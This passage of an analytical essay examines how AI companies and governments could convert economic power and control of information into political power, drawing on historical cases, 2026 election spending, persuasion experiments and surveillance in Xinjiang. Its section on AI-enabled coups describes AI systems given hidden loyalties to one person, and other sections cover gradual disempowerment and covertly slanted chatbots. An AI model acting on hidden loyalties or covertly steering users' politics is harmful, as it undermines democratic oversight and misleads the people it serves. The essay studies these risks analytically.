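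Zingales therefore prefers to look at what companies get rather than what they spend. The Federal Trade Commission dropped a case against Google in 2013, although its staff had concluded in a report that the company was unlawfully maintaining its search monopoly. People from Google and associated companies visited the White House 427 times between January 2009 and October 2015. But the Justice Department sued Google over search in 2020 and won. If influence explains the earlier decision, it protected Google for only seven years.

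### Railway bribery in the Gilded Age

American railways bought influence more openly in the decades after the Civil War. Collis Huntington, who helped build California's railways, thought that if a politician would not do right without a bribe, "it is a man's duty to go up and bribe".

Railways needed politicians because the government supplied much of their land and credit. The managers of the Union Pacific hired their own construction company, Crédit Mobilier, and paid it far more than the work cost. One of them, Oakes Ames, was also a congressman, and in 1867 and 1868 he sold shares in Crédit Mobilier to other members of Congress for much less than they were worth. After a newspaper exposed the sales in 1872, the House censured Ames and one colleague but expelled nobody.

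The journalist Derek Thompson credits the railways with creating the modern lobbying industry. According to The Nation's *Trains in Vain*, the historian Richard White has described the transcontinental lines as incompetence and corruption rewarded. If White is right, political connections saved badly run companies that would have failed under ordinary competition.

However, the railways did not control the government. Maggor's *Escaping the Periphery* argues that American governments imposed price controls on the railways, then the leading sector of the economy, to help manufacturing grow in the West. Several farming states capped railway rates in the 1870s, the Supreme Court upheld their right to do so in 1877, and Congress created a federal regulator in 1887. In 1907 Congress banned corporations from giving money directly to federal candidates. Voters won these measures against the richest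 companies of the time, some of which were paying bribes. But the railways also depended on those voters, who grew the grain they carried and supplied the labour that ran them.

### What AI companies spent on the 2026 elections

Two networks of super PACs, committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums on federal elections, did most of the AI industry's spending on the 2026 midterms. Leading the Future, which wants light regulation and one set of national rules that would override state laws, raised $125 million from donors including OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz (Scripps News, *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election*). Its rival, Public First, which wants stronger safeguards, raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic gave millions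 to a nonprofit linked to Public First on condition that none of the money be spent on elections. Meta announced plans to put $65 million into state contests (Los Angeles Times, *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates*, 2026).

AI super PACs spent $79 million on races for 68 House and Senate seats, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). That is less than 0.01 per cent of a year's spending on AI chips and data centres, so the industry could afford far more.

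The money bought little visible success. The most expensive fight was over Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had co-written the state's AI safety law, the RAISE Act, and was running for Congress. By Stan's figures, Leading the Future spent $8.1 million against him in the Democratic primary and Public First spent about $15 million for him. Bores lost, but the winner had also campaigned on AI safety. In the general election, Leading the Future's largest spending was $4.8 million in support of a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina. She lost to an opponent who had nicknamed her "Data Center Darline". On the same day, voters rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 local and state ballot measures. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said in October that AI money in politics was not working.

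Campaign spending may have more effect in elections that few people follow. In a Republican primary in Montana, a super PAC spent $877,000 on ads for one candidate, who won by 30 points (Los Angeles Times, *'I got crushed'*, 2026). A margin that wide suggests that the loser might have lost anyway. Leading the Future also planned ads about subjects such as immigration, sometimes without mentioning AI, so voters could not easily tell what the donors wanted.

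Win rates are also a poor measure of what the donors got. Sledge calculates that only 5 per cent of the networks' direct spending went to contested general election races. Leading the Future's later spending went mostly to safe seats, where it could hardly change the result but could earn the gratitude of a candidate who was certain to win. The next Congress's votes on a national rulebook will be a better measure of what the spending achieved.

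The two networks partly cancel each other out on regulation, but their donors share an interest in low taxes on AI profits, and no comparable fund would pay for the other side of that debate. Bell and Korinek (2024), in *AI's economic peril to democracy*, worry about a loop like Zingales's that involves the wealthy in general. Inequality weakens democracy by giving the rich more influence and making everyone else more discontented, and a weaker democracy does less to reduce inequality. They expect the loop to speed up if AI displaces workers suddenly.

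### When the state depends on a supplier

The English East India Company went much further than the railways and became a government. Its first charter, in 1600, gave it a monopoly of trade with Asia for 15 years. It kept some form of monopoly for 233 years, according to Zingales. When Parliament chartered a competitor, the company's shareholders bought into it and forced a merger. The company then lent the Treasury £3.2 million, and in return the government renewed the monopoly. Whenever the monopoly came up for renewal, the company lobbied and paid bribes to extend it.

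The company also had its own army, and by 1764 it in effect ruled Bengal. It monopolised the grain trade there and stopped local dealers from storing rice. Drought struck in 1769, and a year later the company raised its land tax. Zingales estimates that the famine that followed killed more than 10 million people, a third of the population, though other estimates are lower. Bengalis had no vote in the company, and its shareholders lived thousands of miles away.

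The company's dependence on the British state eventually brought it down. It came close to bankruptcy in 1772 and asked for a loan. Parliament lent it £1.4 million and used the occasion to start regulating how it governed. In 1784 a government board took charge of the company's political decisions, and Parliament ended its remaining trade monopolies in 1813 and 1833. In 1857 many of its Indian soldiers rebelled, and the following year the Crown took over its territory and army. This was 85 years after the first regulation, and the people of Bengal were still ruled from Britain.

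A modern government can depend on a supplier in a similar way. In June 2025 President Trump threatened to cancel Elon Musk's government contracts, and Musk replied that his company SpaceX would retire the Dragon, the only American spacecraft then carrying crews regularly to the International Space Station. Musk withdrew his threat within hours. SpaceX needed the government's money and permission to launch, and the government had no quick replacement for the Dragon.

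An AI company could gain more leverage than SpaceX if its models assessed taxes, processed benefits and analysed intelligence across government. Its power would depend mainly on how long the government would take to replace it. If several companies sold models of similar quality, a ministry could change supplier in months. But if the ministry had dismissed the staff who understood the work and one supplier was years ahead of the others, ministers would have to think carefully before offending that supplier.

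### Democracy as a bargain

People who own nothing have had political influence partly because the powerful feared or needed them. The economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson developed a theory of democracy from this idea, mainly in *Economic Origins of Dictatorship and Democracy* (2006). In their model, a rich elite governs a poor majority that can sometimes organise a revolution, for example during a war or a slump. The elite could promise higher taxes on itself and more spending on the poor, but the poor have no reason to believe it, because the elite can break its promise once the threat of revolution has passed. Giving the poor the vote makes the promise credible, because they can then set future taxes themselves. The elite agrees if it expects to lose less from redistribution than from repression or revolution.

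In the simplest version, the threat of revolution depends on the elite's share of income, *θ*, and the share of all income that a revolution would destroy, *μ*. The poor now receive 1 − *θ*, and after a revolution they would receive everything left, 1 − *μ*. The poor therefore gain from a revolution if *θ* is greater than *μ*. For example, if the elite receives 60 per cent of income and a revolution would destroy 30 per cent, the income of the poor would rise from 40 to 70 per cent of the current total.

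Automation would increase what the poor could win from a revolution, but it could reduce their chance of winning. Suppose a revolution succeeds with probability *p* and leaves the poor with nothing if it fails. It is then worthwhile only if *p*(1 − *μ*) is greater than 1 − *θ*. If labour's share of income has fallen to 16 per cent, as in the earlier example with an elasticity of 2, and machines guard the elite so well that *p* is 10 per cent, the poor can expect 7 per cent of total income from a revolution and 16 per cent without one. They do not revolt, even though the elite has far more to take. An elite in that position has no need to offer the vote, and one that already shares power might lose little by stopping.

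Some historical evidence supports the theory. The economists Toke Aidt and Peter Jensen found in 2014 that European countries were more likely to extend the vote after revolutionary events in neighbouring countries. Alessandro Lizzeri and Nicola Persico had offered a different explanation in 2004, arguing that much of Britain's nineteenth-century elite wanted a wider electorate because politicians would then compete by providing public goods, such as clean water in crowded cities, rather than favours to a few. If they are right, voting rights depend less on the elite's fear of revolution and would be less at risk if that threat disappeared.

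Governments have also needed soldiers. In *Taxing the Rich* (2016), Kenneth Scheve and David Stasavage found that countries that raised mass armies in the First World War increased taxes on the rich much more than countries that did not. They attribute this to the belief that the rich should sacrifice their wealth if others were risking their lives. That argument for taxing the rich would not apply if drones did the fighting instead of soldiers.

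### The intelligence curse and gradual disempowerment

*The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) applies this reasoning to AI by analogy with the "resource curse", the tendency of some countries rich in oil or minerals to be badly governed. Companies train staff and governments build schools partly because skilled people bring in more revenue and pay more tax. *Breaking the Intelligence Curse (with Luke Drago)* (Future of Life Institute, 2025) summarises the argument that if AI becomes the dominant factor of production, companies and governments lose much of this incentive to invest in people. Leaders could then neglect the population just by putting their money where it earned most, even if they were not cruel or greedy.

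Public pensions suggest that retired people can secure a great deal of money through votes alone, even though they produce little. Governments in rich countries spend about 8 per cent of national income on pensions, and politicians rarely dare to cut them because pensioners vote. But today's workers support pensions partly because they expect to receive one, and a government that ignored a vote to protect pensions would face strikes by those workers.

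*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit and colleagues, 2025) describes how people might lose influence without anyone intending to take it. Economies, states and cultures serve people partly because people make deliberate choices as voters and customers, and partly because these systems need people to run. As AI takes over the work, the systems need people less, so people must rely more on those choices to keep the systems serving them. Each step towards automation makes sense to the person who takes it, because a manager who keeps human staff loses business to one who automates, and a government that slows automation fears falling behind other countries. Problems in one system also spread to the others, since companies that earn more from AI can spend more on shaping laws and public opinion.

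Kulveit and colleagues think that humanity as a whole, including the rich, could lose control this way. If AI systems obey their controllers, as assumed here, the owners would keep their power longer than everyone else. In that case, the outcome for the majority would be much the same under gradual disempowerment and the intelligence curse. A weakness of both arguments is that voters can see automation coming and can use their leverage before they lose it, for instance to tax AI profits while strikes are still effective.

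### Evidence from oil states

Oil states, which political scientists call rentier states, are the nearest thing to a test of the intelligence curse because their governments can live on oil income, with little need to tax their people's work. In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), Michael Ross compared 113 countries between 1971 and 1997 and found that those that relied more on oil exports were less democratic, even after accounting for differences in income. He found signs that oil-rich governments used low taxes and generous spending to reduce demand for democracy, and that they spent more on security forces.

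Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo objected in 2011 that such comparisons can mistake old differences between countries for effects of oil. Saudi Arabia was a monarchy before anyone found oil there, and it might still be one today if no one had. In *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* they instead followed each country over time, in some cases from as early as 1800. Countries did not become less democratic as their income from oil and minerals grew, and in some tests they became more democratic.

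Jørgen Andersen and Ross reanalysed Haber and Menaldo's data in 2014 and found that the result depended on the period. Until the 1970s foreign companies ran most of the oil industry in developing countries and kept much of the income. Governments then nationalised the industry, and since about 1980 oil has been associated with less democracy, even when each country is compared with itself over time. In 2011 Kevin Tsui studied the effect of oil using the timing of discoveries, which depends partly on luck. He estimated that a discovery of 100 billion barrels, an amount few countries have ever found, leaves a country's democracy score almost 20 percentage points below its trend after thirty years.

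On balance, the studies suggest that oil has hindered democracy since the 1970s, mostly by helping autocracies last longer. The evidence that oil destroys established democracies is weaker. Norway had given all adults the vote by 1913, more than half a century before it found large oil fields, and it remains one of the world's most democratic countries. Its parliament taxes oil profits at 78 per cent and puts the state's oil income into a fund now worth about $2 trillion. Venezuela had also been an electoral democracy for four decades when Hugo Chávez took office in 1999, but high oil prices then helped him weaken its courts and legislature.

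Norway is good evidence that a democracy can manage a huge windfall, but it doesn't show whether a democracy would survive if full automation left its people with no labor or wage taxes to withhold. Most Norwegian adults still have jobs, the government still taxes their wages, and a strike could still close the ports.

The Gulf monarchies come closer to that condition. In Qatar, foreigners make up almost nine tenths of the population and do most of the work, but they have little political leverage because the government can deport and replace them. Work gives people power only if they are hard to replace. In Kuwait, many citizens live comfortably on government salaries. They had the strongest elected parliament in the Gulf until 2024, when the emir suspended it for up to four years and met little resistance.

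The analogy with oil also fails in one respect, because AI income goes first to companies, whereas the oil income that seems to harm democracy goes directly to governments. A government would have to tax or nationalise AI companies before it became a rentier state. If it did neither, it would lose tax revenue as wages shrank, and the companies would keep the AI income.

### Soldiers and officials who can refuse

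Someone who controlled enough machines might be able to seize power by force, without buying a government, waiting for people to lose their leverage, or relying on soldiers who could refuse orders. In December 2024 South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law and sent troops to the parliament. A special forces commander later testified that Yoon had ordered him to drag the lawmakers out and that he had not done so. The lawmakers voted against martial law within three hours, and Yoon lifted it.

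Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that advanced AI could remove this obstacle, because the plotters of a coup would need far fewer accomplices if AI systems did the work of soldiers and officials. The paper identifies three dangers. A head of state or the head of a company could make AI systems loyal to one person instead of to the law. Someone could hide such a loyalty in systems that appear to serve everyone. Or a small group could have sole access to AI that is much better than anyone else's at planning and at developing weapons.

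This argument is hypothetical, since nobody has yet attempted such a coup. Armies still consist mostly of people, and even an automated army would need technicians, fuel and replacement parts for some time. A plotter would also need to control most of the armed forces' systems, which is harder if they come from several suppliers. Machines designed to refuse unlawful orders might do so more dependably than soldiers, who have often obeyed such orders, but the outcome would then depend on who decided which orders the machines refused.

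### When the state commands the firm

Critics of premise 3 can reply that states command companies rather than the reverse. A state has police, soldiers and courts, and it can imprison even the richest owner. Mikhail Khodorkovsky was the richest man in Russia when the government arrested him in 2003, and a state company later took over most of his oil business. AIER, an American free-market research institute, similarly argues that Zingales's account of the Medici circle overlooks the possibility that governments control corporations in practice.

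The dispute between Anthropic, a leading AI company, and the US Department of War tested this objection. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the company won a contract worth up to $200 million. That autumn the department demanded the right to use Claude for all lawful purposes. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two, on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

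On February 24, 2026, the secretary of war, Pete Hegseth, gave Anthropic three days to accept. He said that the department had many other suppliers and that none of them would ever have a veto over it. If Anthropic refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the department and its partners, or he might use the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government direct private industry, to compel it to provide Claude without restrictions. Together, the threats treated Anthropic as both a danger to national security and essential to it. Anthropic refused, and on February 27 President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products.

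Two courts have since reached different conclusions. In August Judge Rita Lin of the district court found that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its public criticism. She also ruled that Anthropic was not a supply chain risk as defined in the law Hegseth had used for one of his designations. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that this definition requires an adversary. In September a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a separate designation under a broader law, which covers manipulation of a product by "any person". The majority held that Anthropic, whatever its motive, had manipulated Claude by training it not to do certain tasks. It thought the department could reasonably fear that a defence system might "fail to engage", according to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk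 Designation*.

Anthropic has asked all the judges of the appeals court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on November 18 (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks the full court will probably agree, because since 2018 it has reversed three major rulings that favored the executive.

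So far the dispute only partly supports the objection. The government could exclude Anthropic from defence work because it had other suppliers, so competition among AI companies does protect the state from depending on one of them. But the government did not ruin the company, which filed to sell shares to the public in October. It also kept pursuing a contract with Anthropic immediately after the ban, and by August it was discussing the use of a newer model, Claude Mythos, in sensitive work. The government therefore still depended on Anthropic to some extent, even while the two sides were in court.

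There is a good democratic case for the government's position. Nobody elected Anthropic's founders, and a company that can decide how an army fights has political power without answering to voters. The America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* says that decisions about the conduct of war must stay with officials who answer to the president and the public. It adds that a supplier that can withhold or alter critical technology creates a risk even if it intends no sabotage.

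But when a government defeats a company, power spreads only if other people can overrule the government. When American legislatures capped railway rates, farmers and merchants gained, and they could vote again if the caps failed. Indians gained no vote when the Crown replaced the East India Company. When the Russian state took Khodorkovsky's oil company, control moved from one small group to another. If the government won the Anthropic dispute, the decision would move from a company's founders and trustees to a president and a secretary of war, whom Congress, courts and voters can still check.

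The two uses in dispute could weaken those checks. Mass surveillance would make opposition harder to organise, and autonomous weapons would leave fewer soldiers who could refuse an order. Seventeen former national security officials warned in a court filing that the ruling would let any administration punish a company that fell out of favour and would discourage AI developers from building in safeguards, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*. Congress could instead write limits on both uses into law, which neither a company's founders nor a secretary of war could change alone.

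## What control of information adds

Congress will limit surveillance or autonomous weapons only if enough legislators and voters know what is happening and can agree on a response. The argument's fourth premise is that control of information adds to economic power by interfering with both their knowledge and their ability to agree. The owner of a chatbot or search engine can influence what people read. A government or company can collect information about people, such as their messages and movements. An AI developer can keep knowledge secret, such as what its unreleased models can do.

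These kinds of control depend on monopoly to different degrees. A slanted chatbot loses much of its effect if people also consult a rival with a different slant. Surveillance does not require a monopoly, because a police file on a dissident is just as dangerous if four other agencies hold copies. Secret knowledge is useful only until competitors discover it, which may take a few months.

### The telegraph and the election of 1876

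In the late nineteenth century, the alliance between Western Union and the Associated Press had some of all three. Western Union bought its last large competitors in 1866 and owned nearly all the country's telegraph lines. The Associated Press, a news agency run by newspapers, sent its reports over those lines and was the main source of national news for many papers. Blondheim's *News over the Wires* describes the Associated Press as the first national monopoly in the American private sector and Western Union as the first industrial one.

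In the 1876 presidential election, the Democrat Samuel Tilden won the popular vote and was one electoral vote short of victory, with 20 in dispute. A commission voted eight to seven, along party lines, to give all 20 to the Republican, Rutherford Hayes.

There is good evidence that the Associated Press helped Hayes. William Henry Smith, who ran its western branch, was a friend of Hayes and had promoted his candidacy. Their letters survive. Democrats called the agency the "Hayesociated Press".

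The evidence that Western Union secretly passed Democratic telegrams to the Republicans during the dispute is weaker. The company did keep copies of telegrams, and History News Network's *Communications Companies Have Been Spying on You Since the 19th Century* repeats the legal scholar Tim Wu's account that the company leaked messages to the New York Times, then a Republican paper. But Republicans could have learned how close the result was without a leak. According to HarpWeek, a history site, the former general Daniel Sickles stopped at party headquarters on election night, worked out from the returns that Hayes could still win by one electoral vote, and telegraphed Republicans himself. John Reid, an editor at the Times, later urged the party chairman to tell Republicans in disputed states not to concede. According to The Reconstruction Era's *Counting the Vote in 1876*, Reid took the telegrams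 to Western Union and charged them to the newspaper.

Telegrams certainly leaked in October 1878, when the New York Tribune, another Republican paper, published decoded Democratic messages from the dispute. American Heritage reports that copies from Western Union's files showed Democrats had tried to bribe the boards that could throw out a county's votes. Republicans had also sent men south with bags of money. The published telegrams were genuine, but they embarrassed only the Democrats because only Democratic messages came out.

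Historians cannot show that any of this decided the election, because the result also depended on the state boards, the commission and widespread violence against Black voters in the South. The alliance was hard to remove. Congress tried to regulate it between 1866 and 1900, as *Rehearsal for Media Regulation* (Blondheim, 2004) describes, but the courts eventually did more. In 1945 the Supreme Court ruled that the Associated Press could not let its members block their local competitors from joining.

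### Experiments from search rankings to chatbots

Experiments can isolate the effect of slanted information by randomly choosing who sees it. In 2015 Robert Epstein and Ronald Robertson published five such experiments on search results, with 4,556 undecided voters in the United States and India. The American participants used a mock search engine to read about two candidates for prime minister of Australia. Everyone could open the same 30 web pages, but for some people the pages favouring one candidate were ranked first. Biased rankings could raise the number of people who would vote for the favoured candidate by 20 per cent or more, for example from 50 in a group of 100 to 60. Few participants noticed the bias. The effect was smaller in India, where participants were choosing between familiar candidates in a real election.

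In a 2017 follow-up experiment, warnings reduced the effect, and alternating the results between candidates removed it. These studies show what a search company could do, but they are not evidence that Google has done it.

A chatbot can also answer objections. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 19 models argue for positions on 707 political issues with 76,977 British adults. Participants rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation that lasted nine minutes on average. Talking to a model changed opinions 41 to 52 per cent more than reading a 200-word message from the same model.

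The models were most persuasive when they filled the conversation with facts, or with claims that sounded like facts. Telling a model to use information worked better than telling it to use stories or appeals to moral values. Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than half a point, which should reassure people who fear that chatbots will exploit each person's weaknesses. However, telling the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to rely on information reduced the accurate share of its claims from 78 to 62 per cent. Models told to make more claims made more errors, but false claims did not seem to persuade people better than true ones.

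A follow-up study, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), compared AI with 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who were paid to prepare. The AI moved opinions 4.6 points further than the debaters did. The debaters took a minute and a half to write a reply of about 54 words, while the AI wrote 294 words almost instantly. When the researchers held the AI to human length and speed, its advantage over coached debaters disappeared. That advantage therefore seems to come from volume rather than new insight into people's minds, which favours whoever can afford to deploy AI.

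Other experiments tested assistants that did not openly argue for anything. Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues asked people to write short essays with an autocomplete tool that favoured one side of a debate. Dolan (2026) reports in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* that opinions shifted even among the roughly 30 per cent of participants who accepted none of the suggestions. Most participants denied that the tool had influenced them, and warning them about its bias made no difference.

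An AI assistant can also influence opinion without saying anything false. In *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions*, Shu, Karell and colleagues (2026) gave Americans summaries of a 1919 strike and of student protests in 1968. Those who read GPT-4o's ordinary summaries, which were factually accurate, expressed slightly more liberal opinions afterwards than those who read Wikipedia's.

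The table lists the sizes of these effects and adds results from *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025), a study of chatbots and campaign advertising. The scales differ, so numbers in different rows are not directly comparable.

| Source of influence | Participants | Immediate effect | Effect remaining later |
|---|---|---|---|
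| Search rankings (2015) | 4,556 | 20% or more extra supporters in several tests | Not measured |
| Chatbots on many issues (2025) | 76,977 | 9.4 points out of 100 on average | 36–42% after a month, for GPT-4o |
| Chatbots against experts (2026) | 6,923 | 12.9 points out of 100, among people surveyed again | 1.9 points after 5–10 months |
| Chatbot on student immigration policy (2025) | 5,198 | 0.36 points on a five-point scale | 0.21 points after five weeks |
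| Autocomplete (2026) | 2,582 | Nearly 0.5 points on a five-point scale | Not measured |
| History summaries (2026) | 1,912 | 0.1 points on a five-point scale | Not measured |

Effects on opinions of candidates can be smaller, at least when the candidates are already well known. In an experiment before the 2024 American election, a chatbot that favoured Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her after about six minutes, according to *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025).

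### Why the effects shrink outside experiments

Most of the effect fades within several months, according to a follow-up survey in the 2026 study. Participants in these experiments also agreed to take part, were paid and heard only one side. In an election, people would have to choose to spend ten minutes discussing tax policy with an AI, and the opposing party could respond.

Chen and colleagues tried to measure how hard it is to get people's attention. Their advertisements on Meta's platforms offered people $1 to talk with a chatbot. Of 8,253 people who saw the offer, 73 wrote at least two messages. They estimated that chatbots cost $48 to $74 per persuaded voter, compared with $100 for video advertising.

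The assumptions behind that comparison heavily favour chatbots. Chen and colleagues asked 12 experts how much of an advertisement's effect in an experiment would survive in a real campaign. The median answer was 14 per cent, but the calculation used the lowest answer, 1 per cent, for advertising and assumed that chatbots would keep their full effect. If both keep 14 per cent, advertising costs about $7 per persuaded voter and chatbots cost roughly $340 to $530. A campaign that has to pay for every conversation would do better to buy advertisements.

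A company such as OpenAI, which has 1.2 billion weekly users, doesn't have this problem, because people bring their own questions to its chatbot. Lennart Luettgau and colleagues estimated that 13 per cent of eligible British voters used chatbots for information relevant to their choice in the 2024 election, and use has grown since. Hackenburg and colleagues conclude in the 2026 study that power could go to the suppliers of persuasive AI even if every campaign had equal access to it, because the suppliers decide which positions their models argue for.

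Suppose ten million people vote in a two-candidate election, four million of them use the same chatbot, and its slant persuades 1 per cent of those users to switch sides. The gap between the candidates changes by 80,000 votes, or 0.8 percentage points. That would reverse the result of a very close election but not of most others.

Evidence from real elections suggests that media and online platforms have modest effects on voting. Stefano DellaVigna and Ethan Kaplan compared American towns that received Fox News by 2000 with similar towns that did not, and estimated that the channel raised the Republican share of the presidential vote by 0.4 to 0.7 points. On the day of the 2010 congressional elections, Facebook showed 61 million users a reminder to vote, in most cases with pictures of friends who had already voted. The pictures raised turnout among those who saw them by about 0.4 points.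 The experiment added an estimated 340,000 votes in total, mostly because friends influenced one another. A company that showed such a reminder only to one party's supporters could change an election result without changing anyone's opinion.

Given these figures, it is unlikely that a chatbot's owner could simply choose governments. The figures are weaker evidence about the effect of relying on one assistant for years, which nobody has tested. Repeated conversations might keep renewing an effect that would otherwise fade, or people might learn to discount the assistant's slant.

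### Owners who changed a chatbot's answers

A model's political leanings are easy to change. In *The political preferences of LLMs*, Rozado (2024) used modest amounts of additional training to move models to chosen positions on the political spectrum. An owner can also take a few minutes to change the written instructions that a chatbot receives before each conversation.

The best-documented case is Grok, the chatbot that Musk's xAI built into the social network X. In February 2025 users discovered that Grok had been instructed to ignore sources that said Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. xAI blamed an employee and removed the instruction. In May Grok began to bring up "white genocide" in South Africa in answers to unrelated questions, and xAI blamed an unauthorised change. In July Grok posted antisemitic material after a new instruction not to avoid "politically incorrect" claims,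 and xAI apologised.

Musk also intervened openly. When Grok's answer to a question about the greatest threat to Western civilisation was misinformation, he called the answer idiotic and promised to fix it in the morning. In the next day's version, the answer was low birth rates. Musk could change Grok's politics, but not precisely. The New York Times later put 41 political questions to successive versions of the chatbot. By mid-July, more than half of the answers had moved to the right, mainly on government and the economy, while about a third had moved to the left, mostly on social issues.

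These changes became known because they were crude, the results were public, and some users extracted the instructions. A mild slant in private conversations would be much harder to find. Proving that it was deliberate would also be hard, since the GPT-4o summaries in Shu and colleagues' experiment leaned left without any instruction to do so.

Governments can also dictate chatbots' answers. Since 2023, China has required public chatbots to uphold "core socialist values". *DeepSeek for healthcare* reports that when researchers asked the Chinese model DeepSeek about protests over lead poisoning in Shaanxi province, it defended suppressing the protesting parents and restricting journalists. A government that controls every legal chatbot in its country has a kind of monopoly over information that no company has in a democracy.

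### Surveillance in Xinjiang

A government can also use surveillance to gain power without persuading anyone. If it knows who is organising a protest, it can arrest a few people before the protest begins. Others may then stay at home because they assume that someone is watching them.

The Integrated Joint Operations Platform in Xinjiang, western China, is one of the best-documented surveillance systems. About half of the region's 25 million people belong to mostly Muslim minorities, mainly Uyghurs. Human Rights Watch obtained the mobile app that officials used with the platform and had its code analysed for *China's Algorithms of Repression* (2019). The app prompted officials to record details such as a person's height, blood type and car colour. The system combined these records with data from checkpoints, cameras and phones, then flagged people for investigation. Grounds for suspicion included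 using an unusual amount of electricity, avoiding the front door and having any of 51 internet tools, such as WhatsApp.

In 2019 the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists published a leaked bulletin about one week in June 2017. That week the platform flagged 24,412 people in southern Xinjiang as suspicious. Officials sent 15,683 of them to camps, which the government describes as vocational training centres, and placed 706 in criminal detention.

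Much of the system was simple. Many of its rules took the form "if this, then investigate", and it relied on large numbers of officials to visit homes and enter data. Older systems needed even more labour. East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, had about 90,000 employees and roughly twice as many informants to watch 16 million people.

AI can remove much of that labour. If each of Xinjiang's 25 million people wrote and received 5,000 words of messages a day, people would need about 20 minutes to read each person's messages, and reading everything would take about a million full-time staff. A small language model could process the same messages for about $6 million a year, at a typical price of 10 cents per million tokens (the word fragments that models process). The model would make many mistakes, but a government willing to detain innocent people may accept them. Replacing human readers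 would also remove people who might sympathise with those they watch or talk about their work.

Evidence that such tools suppress dissent extends beyond Xinjiang. In *AI-tocracy* (2023), Martin Beraja and colleagues studied local governments' purchases of facial-recognition systems across China. Officials bought more after unrest, and places that had bought more then had fewer protests under conditions that usually encourage them. Winning these contracts also made the suppliers more innovative.

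Surveillance is most useful to those who already control police and prisons. A company that knows which of its users are planning a strike cannot arrest them, though it could warn their employer. Companies hold the kind of records that Western Union held, because users tell chatbots about their health, work and politics, and a government can demand those records. In 2025 an American court ordered OpenAI to preserve users' conversations, including deleted ones, as possible evidence in a copyright case. The order showed that deleting a conversation does not always put it out of a court's reach.

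### What developers know before everyone else

OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it in March 2023. By the company's own figures, GPT-4 scored in around the top 10% on a simulated bar exam, while the best public model at the time scored in around the bottom 10%. For about seven months, only OpenAI, its partners and its testers knew how far AI had advanced. Microsoft was one of those partners, and when it agreed in January 2023 to invest a reported $10 billion more, it had information that other investors could only guess at.

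A developer that knows its next model can do most of an accountant's work could buy shares in firms that will benefit, or sign long contracts with customers who don't yet know that prices are about to fall. It could also lobby against a rule while legislators are still debating the risks of the previous model. A model that finds flaws in widely used software gives its owner a way into other people's computers until someone fixes the flaws.

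Outsiders often cannot check what a developer tells them. Marciniak points out that researchers without industrial-scale computing power may be unable to reproduce or challenge claims about frontier systems. Employees are the main other source of information, and companies have tried to keep them quiet. In 2024 Vox reported that departing OpenAI staff risked losing equity they had already earned if they refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company. OpenAI dropped the condition after the report. If AI systems take over most of a laboratory's research, fewer people will know enough to speak out.

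A group could gain an advantage from knowledge about persuasion that others lack. To make models more persuasive, Hackenburg and colleagues trained a second model on 56,283 conversations to predict which reply would change a person's opinion most. With its help, a small open-weight model became about as persuasive as an August 2024 version of GPT-4o, so a group with little money could use the same method if it had the data. For the 2026 study, the researchers withheld most of their transcripts, partly because someone could use them to train persuasive models. Chatbot companies have billions of conversations, although few of these record the user's opinion before and after.

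Competition limits how long such secrets last. When several developers are within months of one another, each can expect its rivals to reach the same capability soon. But developers with similar capabilities can still know far more than the legislature that is supposed to regulate them.

### Rivals, distrust and checking

Competition should also weaken the effect of slanted answers when rival chatbots lean in different directions. If one popular chatbot favours the left and another favours the right, their effects on an election partly cancel out, and a user who compares them can see that they disagree. But chatbots from rival companies can share the same slant. Rozado gave political tests to 24 chatbots from various developers and found that most leaned left of centre. The developers did not need to coordinate to produce this result, because they train on similar text with similar methods.

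People also resist a source that they think is against them. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,144 Americans talked to ChatGPT about an economic belief that most economists reject. The chatbot changed fewer minds among those who had first seen a message suggesting that it favoured the opposing party, with a photograph of OpenAI's chief executive beside one of that party's politicians. Participants in *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (2025) generally trusted an assistant that was secretly arguing for higher or lower defence spending, but some whose values conflicted with its message moved the other way.

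Warnings did not work in the autocomplete experiment, perhaps because people find it easier to resist an opponent's argument than a phrase suggested for their own essay. Distrust also has a drawback, since people who dismiss every chatbot as biased will ignore accurate corrections too.

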